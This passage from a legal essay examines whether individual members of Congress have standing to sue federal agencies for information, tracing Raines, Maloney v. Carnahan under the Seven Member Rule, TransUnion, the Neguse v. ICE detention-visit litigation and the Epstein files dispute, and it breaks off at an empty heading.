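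A legislature itself can sue over an institutional injury, as the Supreme Court held in *Arizona State Legislature v. Arizona Independent Redistricting Commission* (2015). Arizona's voters had given the job of drawing congressional districts to an independent commission, and the state legislature sued after votes in both chambers. The Court found that the legislature had standing because it was suing over power it had allegedly lost itself. Byrd and his colleagues, by contrast, had failed to persuade their own houses and could not then sue. In a footnote, the Court warned that a suit between Congress and the President might come out differently.

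The Court further limited legislative standing in *Virginia House of Delegates v. Bethune-Hill* (2019). One chamber of Virginia's legislature tried to defend a district map after the state's attorney general had stopped defending it. The Court held that the chamber lacked standing, partly because the power to draw districts belonged to both chambers together. The Congressional Research Service concludes that the party suing must be the one that suffered the injury. On that principle, a single member cannot sue over a power that belongs to Congress.

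Appeals courts outside Washington have generally been stricter with individual legislators. In *Baird v. Norton*, the Sixth Circuit required enough legislators to join a suit to have changed the result of the vote. The Tenth Circuit went further in *Kerr v. Hickenlooper*, in which Colorado legislators challenged a rule that new taxes need the voters' approval. It first allowed the suit, but after the Arizona decision it held that individual legislators can never sue over an institutional injury alone. To reconcile this rule with *Coleman*, the court reclassified the Kansas senators' injury as personal, because it had affected only the legislators whose votes officials had disregarded.

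A legislator who claims a personal injury must still show that it is real. Representative Bob Schaffer, one of the plaintiffs in *Chenoweth*, also sued over an automatic pay raise he considered unconstitutional. He said receiving it damaged his credibility with voters. The Tenth Circuit dismissed the case because he had no concrete evidence of harm to his reputation.

### Can a statute make the injury personal?

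Byrd's group, like the members in *Chenoweth* and *Campbell*, complained mainly of harm to lawmaking powers the Constitution gives to Congress. The Line Item Veto Act gave members a right to sue, but it did not entitle them to anything an official could withhold. So the Court in *Raines* did not have to decide what happens when a statute entitles particular members to something and an agency refuses to provide it.

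Under footnote 3 of *Raines*, Congress cannot authorize a suit by someone who has not been injured. But Congress can create a legal right whose denial is itself an injury, as it did in FOIA. It remains uncertain whether members can hold such a right for themselves when Congress gives it to them because of their office, and footnote 3 does not resolve this.

Rehnquist's reasons for distinguishing *Powell* lead to different answers for information requests. If the test is whether the injury falls on all members equally, a refused request looks like a personal injury, because only the members who made it go without the information. Footnote 7 gives this view some support. The plaintiffs had imagined a law that barred first-term members from voting on appropriations, and a justice had asked about one that gave Iowa's senators half a vote on hog farming. The Court set these examples aside because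 Byrd's group had not suffered such discrimination. Breyer took this as a concession that some official injuries might be enough for standing. Even the Tenth Circuit's strict *Kerr* decision helps a little, since it defined an institutional injury as one that affects all members equally.

If the test is whether the claim would pass to a successor, the members' case is weaker. When a representative leaves the oversight committee, the right to use the Seven Member Rule passes to the replacement. In 2019, after two district judges had dismissed suits under the rule, the Congressional Research Service concluded that the source of the right mattered more than the number of members affected. Bork had anticipated the issue in *Barnes*. He objected that if officials could sue over their constitutional powers, an interest created by statute or regulation ought to be enough as well, and any agency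 that thought another had intruded on its authority could then go to court.

The successor test is difficult to reconcile with Rehnquist's own example of a personal entitlement, a seat in Congress, because nobody keeps a seat after retiring. Of the things Powell lost, only the back pay would clearly have remained his to claim after retiring. Personal entitlements must therefore include at least one thing that a person holds only as a member. In *Maloney*, the judges of the D.C. Circuit disagreed about whether information requested under the Seven Member Rule is another.

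## Is a refused information request an injury to the member or to Congress?

By the time the hotel case reached the D.C. Circuit, the government had conceded that § 2954 gives committee members a right to information, and that people normally suffer an injury when an agency withholds what a statute entitles them to. It also accepted that these members could have sued if they had requested the same records under FOIA. It denied only that a refusal injures the requesters when the statute gives the right to legislators alone.

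### Informational injury

The Supreme Court set out the basic rule in *Public Citizen v. Department of Justice* (1989). Two advocacy groups wanted records of an American Bar Association committee that advised the Justice Department on candidates for judgeships. They relied on the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which opens the records of certain government advisory bodies to the public. As Mank recounts, the association objected that the groups had the same complaint as every other citizen. The Court answered that many people might request the same record under FOIA too, and that those who are refused still have standing. The groups still lost because the Court held that the Act did not cover the committee.

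In *Akins* (1998), voters believed that the American Israel Public Affairs Committee, a lobbying group, met the legal definition of a political committee and so had to disclose its donors and spending. The Court found a concrete injury because the information would have helped the voters evaluate candidates.

*Spokeo v. Robins* (2016) concerned a company that had mishandled a man's personal information. The Court said that an injury must be both concrete (real) and particularized (personal to the plaintiff), two requirements that judges had often treated as one. An incorrect zip code in someone's file might break the law without doing real harm. But the Court cited *Public Citizen* and *Akins* as cases in which a plaintiff "need not allege any additional harm beyond the one Congress has identified".

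The D.C. Circuit uses a two-part test from *Friends of Animals v. Jewell* (2016). Plaintiffs must claim that a statute, as they read it, requires someone to disclose the information to them, and that going without it causes them the type of harm Congress wanted to prevent by requiring disclosure.

Having to show that type of harm puts legislators in an awkward position. Congress gave them access under § 2954 to help with committee work, so they have to say that the refusal hampered that work. The complaint in the hotel case listed seven ways it had done so, the last being that it impaired the members' ability to recommend legislation. Judges who think such suits belong to Congress then quote those passages as proof that the injury was to Congress rather than to the members.

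### What TransUnion may add

Six months after the D.C. Circuit ruled for the members, the Supreme Court made informational injuries harder to prove in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit bureau, had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. It had sent misleading reports on 1,853 of them to other businesses. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the other 6,332 people could not sue over the false flags because nobody outside the company had seen them.

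The plaintiffs also complained about the form in which TransUnion had sent them their own files. The federal government, in a brief as a non-party, called this an informational injury. The Court disagreed because the plaintiffs had received the information, only in the wrong format. It added that *Public Citizen* and *Akins* involved laws that entitle all members of the public to information. It also faulted the plaintiffs for identifying no "downstream consequences" and quoted an appeals court's statement that an informational injury without "adverse effects" does not satisfy Article III.

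The point about format helps members of Congress, since GSA refused to hand over the hotel records in any form. The other two points may hurt them. Mank argues that *Public Citizen* and *Akins* no longer support standing under § 2954, because that statute benefits only the members of two committees. Members can easily show adverse effects on their congressional work, he says, but under *Raines* only a chamber can sue over those effects. Members would have to show effects on their personal lives, which he doubts they could do.

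Mank probably reads the passage on public-disclosure laws too broadly. The Court was explaining why two precedents did not control a dispute about formatting. It did not hold that only a right shared by the whole public can support an informational injury. The Privacy Act entitles people to see government records about themselves, and nobody else shares that right. If Mank were correct, people might also lack standing when an agency refuses to show them their own records.

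In *Maloney v. Carnahan* (2022), D.C. Circuit judges disagreed about *TransUnion* when they considered whether to rehear the hotel case. Judge Patricia Millett, who had written the ruling for the members, cited *TransUnion* as confirming that people who do not receive required information have standing. That slightly overstates the decision, because the Supreme Court was only describing what the plaintiffs before it had not alleged. Judge Neomi Rao cited *TransUnion* for the rule that a concrete injury needs a close parallel in history or common law, and she found none for a legislator's suit against an agency.

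Other appeals courts have enforced the adverse-effects requirement, but not equally strictly. In *Campaign Legal Center v. Scott* (2022), the Fifth Circuit dismissed a suit by civil rights groups seeking Texas's records of registered voters it suspected of not being citizens. The groups had not shown how lacking the records harmed anyone. In *Kelly v. RealPage* (2022), the Third Circuit let people sue a tenant-screening company that had omitted its sources from the files it sent them. The court required only some adverse consequence related to the statute's purpose. A committee member who cannot assess a government lease could meet that standard, unless the court decided that the consequence fell on Congress rather than the member. Neither court had to consider that problem because neither case involved legislators.

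### The hotel lease

In August 2013, GSA leased the Old Post Office, a federal building in Washington, to a company owned by Donald Trump and three of his children, who turned it into a hotel. The lease barred any "elected official of the Government of the United States" from sharing in it or benefiting from it. Trump became such an official when he took office as president in January 2017.

Representative Elijah Cummings, the oversight committee's senior Democrat, had started asking about the lease soon after the election. In December 2016, he and ten colleagues invoked the Seven Member Rule, and on January 3 GSA gave them lease amendments, a budget estimate and monthly income statements. Three days after the inauguration, Cummings and three others asked what GSA would do about the apparent breach of the lease. They also requested the hotel's newer monthly reports, documents about liens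 against it, and GSA's correspondence with the company and the Trump transition team.

GSA replied that it would review such a request if the members made it under § 2954. Eight of them did so on February 8, 2017, and asked for an answer within five days. GSA did not respond. In March, its contracting officer announced that the company was complying fully with the lease. The members wrote again in June and July, and on July 17 GSA sent the one-page refusal that repeated OLC's view of individual members' authority.

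Seventeen Democrats sued in November 2017. GSA then said it would treat their letters as FOIA requests, which did not satisfy them. In 2018 District Judge Amit Mehta dismissed the case, then called *Cummings v. Murphy*, for lack of standing.

Mehta, like Judge Morrow in the Medicare case, thought the injury was institutional because the members had the right only by virtue of holding their seats. But he conceded that it was much narrower than the injury in *Raines*. Only the members who signed the letters had lost anything, and he thought their refused request was about as concrete an injury as a defied subpoena. He was prepared to accept that *Raines* might let individual members sue over some institutional injuries of this sort.

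Mehta ruled against the members because of the other considerations in *Raines*. Courts had almost no history of enforcing the rule, the members had not asked the House to authorize their suit, and they could still try to persuade their colleagues to issue a subpoena. Mank prefers this ruling to the D.C. Circuit's, which replaced it, and criticizes the D.C. Circuit for not engaging with Mehta's more detailed account of institutional injury.

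The Democrats won the House in November 2018 and could then have tried to subpoena the records, but they continued their appeal. Cummings died a few days before the D.C. Circuit heard the case in October 2019, and the case took the name of another plaintiff, Representative Carolyn Maloney. The court reversed Mehta by two votes to one on December 29, 2020.

### Whose right is it?

Judge Millett wrote the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion, which Judge David Tatel joined. She reasoned that the refusal deprived only the members who had requested the records. The 34 other committee members and nearly 400 other representatives had not asked for them, so they lost nothing. In Millett's view, the refusal did not harm the House either, because § 2954 gives the right to the information to the members who request it, not to the chamber.

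Millett reasoned that an injury can be personal even if it is tied to public office. Powell held his seat and salary only because voters had elected him to Congress, yet losing them injured him personally. She thought the test was whether an official had violated a legal right that the legislator held individually. The need for seven signatures did not change her view, because several people can sign one FOIA request and each still has standing.

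She then turned to the considerations that Mehta had found decisive. Both houses had opposed the suit in *Raines*, but neither had opposed this one, and both had passed the statute that created the right. The members also could not get the same remedy through a vote. A committee majority can already subpoena what it wants, so requiring its approval would make the statute pointless.

Judge Douglas Ginsburg, dissenting, agreed that the refusal was a concrete harm but denied that it was particularized. The members wanted the records so they could look for mismanagement and propose legislation. Investigating agencies for that purpose is the work of the House, so he concluded that the refusal had injured the House.

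Ginsburg also pointed out that the Supreme Court had condemned congressional investigations that serve the investigators' "personal aggrandizement", so a truly personal inquiry would be illegitimate. This argument uses "personal" in two senses, since a legislator can hold a right individually and use it only for public purposes.

Ginsburg's comparison with *Hollingsworth v. Perry* (2013) is more useful. In that case, the sponsors of a California ballot measure wanted to defend it in court. State law gave them a special role in the process, but the Supreme Court held that they had no more personal stake in the measure than other citizens. Ginsburg thought committee members likewise had a special role but no injury of their own. Millett answered that the sponsors had wanted a court to uphold a law, whereas the requesters would receive documents if they won.

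Ginsburg argued that the statute would still be useful under his view because agencies usually grant routine requests. He cited Antonin Scalia, who as head of OLC told a Senate subcommittee in 1975 that members could use § 2954 to obtain "routine information". But under this view, a minority can rely on the statute only when the agency is willing to answer.

On August 8, 2022, the D.C. Circuit declined to rehear the case en banc. Rao dissented, joined by Judges Karen Henderson and Justin Walker and by Ginsburg, and went further than Ginsburg had in 2020. She argued that Congress's power to investigate comes entirely from its power to legislate, which belongs to the two houses and not to their members, and that Congress cannot give away pieces of that power by statute. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court had refused to let a single house veto executive decisions, and in 1991 it struck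 down an arrangement that let a board of members of Congress veto decisions about Washington's airports. For the same reason, Rao wrote, Congress could not turn its power of inquiry into a private right for seven members.

Millett replied that the right came from a law that both houses had passed and President Coolidge had signed, not from that power. She said Congress had enacted it under the same authority it later used for FOIA. She added that Rao was really asking whether § 2954 is constitutional, which is a question of merits, not standing.

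Millett has the stronger argument here. The laws in Rao's examples let legislators overturn others' decisions, while giving a member a lease document changes nobody's rights. Rao's more persuasive point is that § 2954 resembles an internal rule. The House and Senate normally divide investigative work among their members by rule, and judges generally refuse to enforce those rules. She also worried that one house could not take back by rule what a statute had given its members, but protection from such a change is much of the statute's value to a minority.

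### When a member leaves

Rehnquist's point in *Raines* that a retiring member's claim passes to the successor applies only partly to a request under § 2954. Members who leave the committee lose their claim to the information, as Mehta emphasized, but their replacements do not acquire it. Millett explained that the right to make requests goes with the committee seat, while the injury comes from asking and being refused. A new member could therefore sue only after joining a new request that the agency refused.

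Rao thought this explanation undermined the comparison with Powell, who would have been owed his back pay even after leaving Congress. The requesters would be owed nothing once they left, and in her view an injury that disappears when a member leaves office cannot be personal. Her test distinguishes the requesters' claim from Powell's claim to his salary, but not from his claim to his seat, which Rehnquist also counted as a personal entitlement. The successor argument therefore slightly favors the members, because nobody inherits their claim.

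If the injury ends when a member leaves office, as Millett reasons, an agency can gain from delay at the expense of members who sue. Representatives serve two-year terms, and this case took more than three years to produce an appeals ruling, which addressed only standing. Maloney left the House in January 2023, so by Millett's reasoning her injury had ended before the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case, though other plaintiffs were still in office.

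### The comparison with FOIA

Millett relied heavily on the government's concession that these members could sue under FOIA. She wrote that if Congress had amended FOIA to list the members of the two committees among the people who may request records, their injury after a refusal would be the same as any other requester's. She saw no reason the injury should be different because Congress had put the right in a separate section of the U.S. Code.

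Ginsburg and Rao thought the comparison to FOIA requesters ignored what makes legislators different. FOIA treats legislators like anyone else and lets requesters use what they get for any purpose, while Section 2954 covers only matters within the committee's jurisdiction. Ginsburg added that the D.C. Circuit used to treat congressional and private plaintiffs alike when deciding standing, but abandoned that approach because of *Raines*.

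Rao also argued that when members sue under FOIA, courts treat them as private citizens. Her main example was *EPA v. Mink* (1973), in which 33 representatives sought government records. The trial judge dismissed the claims they brought as members of Congress but let them continue as citizens. The appeals court did not review that part of the ruling, so the issue never reached the Supreme Court.

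The history supports Rao, but it does not show that an official purpose defeats standing. Representatives can use FOIA to get a record for a committee hearing, and the government agrees that they may sue if the agency refuses. So the dissenters' objection must be that § 2954 gives the right to members because of their office. The FOIA comparison cannot answer that objection, because a representative's right under FOIA does not depend on holding office.

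Mank, by contrast, argues that because members can already use FOIA, courts can read § 2954 narrowly and avoid a conflict with the executive. That reading would leave committee members with the same rights as everyone else, subject to FOIA's nine exemptions. Ginsburg noted that GSA had already given the plaintiffs everything FOIA entitled them to, but they still lacked records they wanted.

### The predicted flood of suits

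Ginsburg warned that the consequences of the ruling were "sure to be ruinous" because a minority party, or its ideological fringe, could harass agencies and their senior officials with lawsuits that the House majority did not want. Rao pointed out that members already send agencies thousands of requests a year, which the two sides usually settle by negotiation. She argued that members would have less reason to bargain if they could sue. She also saw nothing in the court's reasoning to stop Congress from giving the same right to a single member.

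Millett answered that the rule had existed since 1928 without causing a flood of litigation, "or even a puddle". Every member had also been able to sue under FOIA since 1966. She added that judges cannot use Article III to keep out suits they consider bad policy. Mank thinks she decided the case wrongly, but calls Ginsburg's warning "histrionic" and speculates that Ginsburg meant it to attract the Supreme Court's attention.

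The scarcity of past lawsuits under the rule is weaker evidence than Millett suggested. Before 2020, no appeals court had said that members could sue under it, and the two district judges who had ruled on their standing had both said they could not. FOIA's history is also incomplete evidence, because its exemptions make many suits hopeless, and a statute without exemptions would be more tempting to litigate.

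But Ginsburg and Rao also overstated the danger. Standing would not by itself have produced any documents, because the other issues in the case were still undecided. It would therefore have given a minority only modest bargaining power. The number of suits has little bearing on whether a refusal injures the people who asked.

### The Supreme Court takes the case

The Biden administration inherited the case and, on November 4, 2022, Solicitor General Elizabeth Prelogar asked the Supreme Court to review the D.C. Circuit's decision. The members' lawyers, Nelson, Vladeck and Zieve (2023), opposed review in *Respondents' Brief in Opposition*. They described the case as one about a "personal, statutory right" to information, which assumed that the injury was to the members rather than to Congress. Prelogar (2023), in *Reply Brief for the Petitioner*, argued that the decision was wrong and that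 nothing since November had reduced the need to review it. According to the Associated Press (2023), the Justice Department worried that the ruling could lead to a flood of lawsuits from individual members.

On May 15, 2023, the Supreme Court agreed to decide in *Carnahan v. Maloney* (2023) whether individual members of Congress have standing to sue an agency for information they requested under § 2954. A decision would have settled the issue for every federal court.

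Three weeks later, on June 7, the Court received a letter saying that the members had dropped their lawsuit in the district court. Roll Call's *Supreme Court dismisses case on House oversight lawsuit from 2017* (2023) reported that they also asked the justices not to decide the issue. Dropping the suit spared them a possible defeat that would have bound courts nationwide, but it put the ruling they had won at risk. A week after the letter, Prelogar told the Court that the case was moot.

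On June 26, 2023, the Supreme Court vacated the D.C. Circuit's judgment and told that court to dismiss the case (*Order List*, 2023). Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented without giving reasons. She would have dismissed the government's petition as improvidently granted, meaning that the Court should not have taken the case. Dismissing the petition would have left the ruling for the members in force.

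A concurrence Jackson wrote that December, reproduced in SCOTUSblog's *Payne v. Biden* (2023), may explain her vote. She wrote that a party asking for vacatur should have to show that fairness entitles it to that relief. She went along with vacatur in that case because the Court's established practice is to grant it when the side that won in the lower court makes the case moot by its own action. The practice protects the losing side from being stuck with a ruling it can no longer appeal. It also applied to the *Maloney* plaintiffs, who had won in the D.C. Circuit and then ended the case themselves.

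### What the vacated ruling is worth

Because *Maloney* was vacated, no judge has to follow it. A district judge in Washington may dismiss an identical suit, and a D.C. Circuit panel may uphold the dismissal without asking the full court to overrule *Maloney*. The Supreme Court vacated the judgment because the case had ended, without saying that Millett was wrong, so a judge who finds her reasoning convincing may still adopt it. Judges may also adopt the reasoning in the dissents by Ginsburg and Rao, which never had binding force.

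The older precedents still bind judges in Washington, and each side can cite some of them. The en banc court wrote in *McGahn* that denying people information they claim a legal right to is a "quintessential" injury, and *Friends of Animals* provides the test for that injury. *Raines*, *Chenoweth* and *Campbell* prevent individual members from suing over harm to Congress's powers. Most of these decisions predate Mehta's 2018 ruling. A judge deciding the question now would also have to consider *TransUnion*.

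The 2022 vote on rehearing does not show what most of the D.C. Circuit's judges think. Eight active judges took part, and three, Henderson, Rao and Walker, said that members lack standing. Among the other five, only Millett explained her vote. Judges can vote against rehearing a case for many reasons besides agreeing with the panel.

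## How have legislators' information claims fared since 2023?

The D.C. Circuit now has another chance to decide whether individual members of Congress can sue an agency that denies them information. In *Neguse v. ICE*, thirteen House Democrats are challenging limits on their visits to immigration detention facilities. They do not rely on the Seven Member Rule, but the government's main objection is the same as in *Maloney*. It argues that oversight belongs to Congress, so a member who is kept from doing it has suffered no personal injury.

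### Section 527 and the notice policy

The members rely on Section 527, a rider (a condition that Congress attaches to a spending law) in the annual law that funds the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Under the rider, as quoted in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), none of the law's money "may be used to prevent" a member of Congress from entering a facility where DHS detains or houses noncitizens, if the member comes "for the purpose of conducting oversight". DHS also may not use the money to make temporary changes that alter what a visiting member sees. The rider does not require members to give notice, though DHS may ask their staff for 24 hours' notice. Congress has included the same language in every annual DHS spending law since fiscal year 2020.

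As late as mid-June 2025, guidance on the website of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the part of DHS that runs immigration detention, told members of Congress they could visit detention facilities unannounced. The guidance excluded ICE's field offices, on the theory that officers only process people there and do not house them. Later that month, ICE began requiring seven days' notice for visits to detention facilities, and only the Secretary of Homeland Security could shorten that period.

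Representative Veronica Escobar of Texas was among the first members ICE turned away. Her staff emailed on July 8 to arrange a visit the next day to a detention center in her El Paso district. She had heard of physical abuse by guards and poor medical care there. ICE refused the request, and refused again when she went anyway. It later offered July 17, but House votes kept her in Washington that day and three of her staff went instead, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers stress need for immigration site visits without delays* (2026). Representatives Joe Neguse, Jamie Raskin and Bennie Thompson tried to tour a field office in Chantilly, Virginia. Officials refused on the grounds that it was not a detention facility, but confirmed that it had a holding area that people were not free to leave.

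The wait matters because a facility can change in a week. Thompson described fresh paint, new flowers and detainees moved out of solitary confinement before members arrived. Another Democrat, April McClain Delaney, got into a Baltimore site about seven weeks after asking, and detainees told her that staff had cleaned it just before her visit. Both members oppose the policy, but their accounts describe the problem that the ban on temporary changes was written to prevent.

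Neguse and eleven other House Democrats sued on July 30, 2025, in the federal district court in Washington. They brought the case under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general statute for challenging federal agency action in court.

### Why Judge Cobb found standing

Judge Jia Cobb suspended both policies on December 17, 2025, while the case continued. At this early stage the members had to show only a "substantial likelihood" that they had standing, so her ruling was not final. She found that they had probably suffered two kinds of injury.

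One injury was being kept out of a building, which Cobb compared to earlier disputes over access to federal property, including a reporter's exclusion from White House press events and an order restricting a law firm's employees from government buildings. Courts had decided those cases without questioning the plaintiffs' standing. Members who request documents under § 2954, the Seven Member Rule, cannot claim this kind of injury.

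The other was an informational injury, though the information was not in any document. Cobb reasoned that Section 527 entitles members to see a facility as it is when they ask to enter. She assumed, without deciding, that *TransUnion* requires a plaintiff to show adverse effects from the lack of information. She found that the members met that requirement because they were less able to help constituents, conduct oversight and draft bills without the information. Cobb also cited *National Security Archive v. CIA* (2024), in which the D.C. Circuit noted that *TransUnion* had not expressly overruled *Public Citizen*. Her ruling is hard to reconcile with Mank's view that only a chamber can sue over effects on congressional work.

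The government answered that *Raines* barred the suit regardless of the injury. It said any right to visit belonged to Congress as a whole because every member held it equally. Cobb agreed that every member could ask to visit but thought that, as under FOIA, a refusal injured only the members who had asked.

The government also argued that members can sue only over harm they suffer in a personal capacity. Cobb thought *Powell* disproved this, because Powell had lost a seat in Congress. She also cited footnote 7 of *Raines*, which discusses first-term members losing their votes on appropriations, a loss they could suffer only in an official capacity.

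The government's third argument was closer to the dissents in *Maloney*. It argued that a legislator who seeks information for oversight acts as an agent of the whole legislature. Cobb called this a "novel proposition" and found no support for it. She adopted Judge Millett's 2022 answer to Judge Rao, that the members' right came from a statute, not from Congress's inherent power to investigate. Neither Millett's opinion nor the vacated decision bound her.

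Cobb also rejected the argument that the members should use politics instead. In *Mazars*, the Supreme Court had said that Congress and the executive usually settle information disputes through the political "hurly-burly". Cobb replied with a line from *Macbeth*, that the "hurly-burly's done". The members' side had already won the political fight when Congress passed Section 527, and President Trump had signed a law extending it as recently as November 12, 2025. In *Campbell*, the D.C. Circuit had pointed to Congress's power to cut off money. Congress had used that power here, but the members said the agency was spending the money anyway. This is the best part of her opinion because it explains why the self-help cases do not fit a suit to enforce a law that Congress has already passed.

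For similar reasons, Cobb declined to dismiss the case under the doctrine of equitable discretion. She also found that the members probably had a cause of action under the APA and that both policies probably violated Section 527. The government did not appeal.

### The same policy with different money

Members then made several unannounced visits without incident. But on January 8, 2026, Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, reissued the seven-day requirement in almost the same words. She told ICE to enforce it only with money from the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a 2025 law that gave DHS separate funding, including $45 billion for detention. Section 527 does not mention that law.

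Noem said the policy would protect members, staff and detainees. Roll Call's *Lawmakers again challenge limits on ICE detention facility visits* (2026) quotes her complaint that unannounced visits pulled officers from their normal duties and that "circus-like publicity stunts" were replacing legitimate oversight. She did not publish the memorandum at first. Members learned of it on January 10, when officials stopped Representative Kelly Morrison and colleagues at a federal building near Minneapolis, three days after a DHS officer shot and killed Renee Good in Minnesota. Morrison became the thirteenth plaintiff.

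The members first asked Cobb to enforce her December ruling. She refused because the January memorandum was a new policy, which they had to challenge separately. They amended their complaint, and on February 2 she temporarily blocked the policy. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Neguse v. U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement* records that this order protected only the thirteen plaintiffs. Noem reissued the policy the same day, noting that the annual funding covered by Section 527 had run out on January 30. Congress renewed the funding the next day, and it lapsed again on February 14.

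Cobb ruled for the members again on March 2 in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026). The government had newly argued that the members lacked standing because they were now complaining about misuse of the 2025 money, and the 2025 law gave them no rights. Cobb disagreed, because the members still claimed that DHS had used restricted money to keep them out. But she conceded that if DHS had paid for every part of the policy with the 2025 money, the members would probably lack standing.

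The case depended on what it means to "use" money. The government said Section 527 covered only activities that directly prevent entry, not overhead that DHS would pay for anyway. Cobb thought it covered all the resources needed to write and enforce the policy, including officials' salaries. Two earlier cases supported her interpretation. In one, Congress had barred the Interior Department from spending money on final decisions to list species as endangered. The Ninth Circuit held that the department could not finish listing a California frog, even though only in-house review remained, because that review would use paid employees and government offices. In the other, the D.C. Circuit interpreted a ban on funding electric instruments in federal prisons to cover the cost of storing and supervising them.

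Cobb found that DHS had probably used restricted money both to create the January policy and to enforce it. The later lapse in funding did not change the outcome because, according to Roll Call's *Judge again blocks DHS policy on lawmaker detention center visits* (2026), she treated the case as a "backwards-looking challenge" to what the agency had done when it made its decision. Cobb's *Order* (2026) postponed the effective date of the policy itself, so this time the terms of the relief did not limit it to the plaintiffs.

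However, Cobb rejected the members' broadest argument, that Section 527 forbids DHS to keep them out no matter which fund pays. Section 527 covers money appropriated by "this Act", while another rider in the same law covers money in "this or any other Act". If DHS could separate its accounts completely, it could therefore impose the notice rule again, and she thinks the members would then probably be unable to sue.

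### Judge Rao's objection

The government appealed within a day and asked the D.C. Circuit to pause Cobb's ruling during the appeal. Judges Cornelia Pillard, Robert Wilkins and Neomi Rao refused in the court's *Order* (2026) of May 8. The order says only that the government had not met the strict requirements for such relief, so it does not show what Pillard and Wilkins think about standing.

Rao wrote separately to say that the members lack standing. She repeated the view from her 2022 dissent in *Maloney* that the power to investigate belongs to Congress and that a statute cannot turn it into a personal right. Section 527 lets members into detention centers only "for the purpose of conducting oversight", and the members acknowledged that they hold this right only by virtue of their offices. Rao considered this decisive because even a member who visits a detention center alone is exercising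 a power that belongs to Congress.

She also saw no historical precedent for a congressional power to "patrol Executive Branch facilities" or for lawsuits to enforce such a power. She read *Raines* as having already rejected the members' argument, even though the Line Item Veto Act authorized members to sue. That comparison is weak because the *Neguse* plaintiffs say Section 527 gives them access, which is more than permission to sue.

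In a footnote that may be a bigger problem for the members than the rest of her opinion, Rao doubted that Section 527 creates any personal right. The section bars DHS from spending money on certain things, she wrote, but provides "no affirmative authority for members to visit facilities". She added that courts should not readily assume that Congress meant to create such an unusual right.

Cobb had answered a similar argument in December by reasoning that an agency cannot act without spending money, so if it may not spend anything to stop a member at the door, it has to let the member in. She also relied on the notice rule. Congress allowed DHS to require 24 hours' notice from staff and said nothing similar about members, which suggests that members need not give any. The spending argument worked well in December, when everyone agreed that DHS had used restricted money, but it is less convincing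 after January, because a right to enter would not normally depend on which account pays the guard. The notice rule is also less direct than the members would like, because it says only that *this section* does not require notice, which is not quite the same as forbidding DHS to require it.

Still, the doubt is mostly about what the statute means, which is normally a merits question. Cobb made the same point, but considered the meaning of Section 527 when deciding standing because the *Raines* test requires personal entitlement.

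Rao still voted against the government because it had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm during the appeal. The government described one security incident, involving the mayor of Newark and Representative LaMonica McIver at an ICE facility, but did not explain how a lack of notice had caused it. An ICE official said in a declaration that unannounced visits are "highly disruptive" but gave no details. The members had described many short-notice visits since 2019 that went smoothly. Rao considered the question close and suggested that the government could offer more evidence next time, or argue that a court order issued without jurisdiction is itself an irreparable harm.

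### The appeal

The government asked the D.C. Circuit to dismiss the suit for lack of standing (Foretek, 2026, *DOJ Asks Appeals Court To Toss ICE Facility Access Case*). A month later, the members asked the court to uphold Cobb's ruling, defending both her finding that they could sue and her view that they would probably win (Varona, 2026, *US Reps Tell DC Circ. ICE Oversight Notice Policy Is Unlawful*).

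Meanwhile, the members urged the district court to order the government to produce by August 13 its records on how it had made the policy (Law360, *Lawmakers Push Court For ICE Records On Visit Policy*). The court then paused the case until the appeal is over (Law360, *Judge Stays ICE Oversight Visit Case Pending Appeal*).

The Dispute Index's *Neguse v. ICE* (2026) lists the argument for November 3, 2026, before Judges Wilkins, Gregory Katsas and Bradley Garcia. Only Wilkins took part in the May order. No decision had been reported by early December.

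### A spending limit and a duty to answer

A ruling in *Neguse* may not decide whether members can sue under § 2954, because the two statutes differ in ways that help the members in one case and hurt them in the other.

Under Section 2954, an agency "shall submit" the information, and it cannot avoid that duty by paying its lawyers from another account. The government told Cobb that Section 527 differed from FOIA because it contained no "mandatory direction to supply information". Section 2954 does contain one, so neither that argument nor Rao's footnote would work against it. Section 2954 is also permanent, while Section 527 protects members only as long as Congress keeps renewing it.

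Section 527 names "a Member of Congress", and one member can use it without six colleagues or a seat on a particular committee, which makes the right easier to call personal. But every member has it, so the government can argue that ICE's policy injures all of them equally. The Seven Member Rule covers a much smaller group, so a refusal injures fewer people, but its link to a committee makes a request look more like the committee's business. Cobb's focus on who asked and was refused would resolve both problems in the members' favor.

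If the D.C. Circuit holds that being turned away from a building is a personal injury, the *Neguse* plaintiffs could win without any decision on informational injury, but a group refused documents would gain only part of the reasoning it needs. If the court holds that Section 527 creates no right to enter, § 2954 would be largely unaffected. A holding that no right given to members for oversight can be personal would be the worst result for users of the Seven Member Rule, because it would leave them with little to argue in the Washington courts.

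### The Epstein files

In July 2025, Senate Democrats requested the Epstein files from the Justice Department under § 2954. The department had not handed them over by November, when Congress passed the Epstein Files Transparency Act. The Act ordered the Attorney General to publish the department's unclassified records on Epstein within 30 days. The department released only part of them by the December 19 deadline.

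Senator Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, responded with a resolution directing the Senate itself to sue. A suit by the Senate would avoid the rule that individual members cannot sue over an injury to Congress. But the resolution would need a majority vote, and Republicans controlled the Senate.

Representatives Ro Khanna, a Democrat, and Thomas Massie, a Republican, had led the effort to pass the Act in the House. In January 2026 they asked Judge Paul Engelmayer in New York to appoint a neutral person to supervise the release. They made the request in the criminal case against Epstein's associate Ghislaine Maxwell, which Engelmayer was overseeing, rather than in a suit of their own. He refused, saying the criminal case gave him no authority to supervise the department's compliance with the Act, but noted that they could bring a separate suit or use Congress's own powers.

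His decision leaves largely open whether members can enforce a statutory right to information, since Khanna and Massie were not parties to the criminal prosecution. The Act also differs from § 2954 and Section 527 because it requires publication to everyone. A member who sued under it could claim to lack information owed to the whole public, as the voters did in *Akins*, without relying on their office.

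## What must legislators prove once they have standing?

A legislator who has standing must still argue the rest of the case. The hotel plaintiffs dropped their suit before a judge ruled on GSA's other defenses (cause of action, equitable discretion and the scope of § 2954) or on its later claims of privilege, so the next group to sue under the Seven Member Rule will find little law on these points.

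### A cause of action

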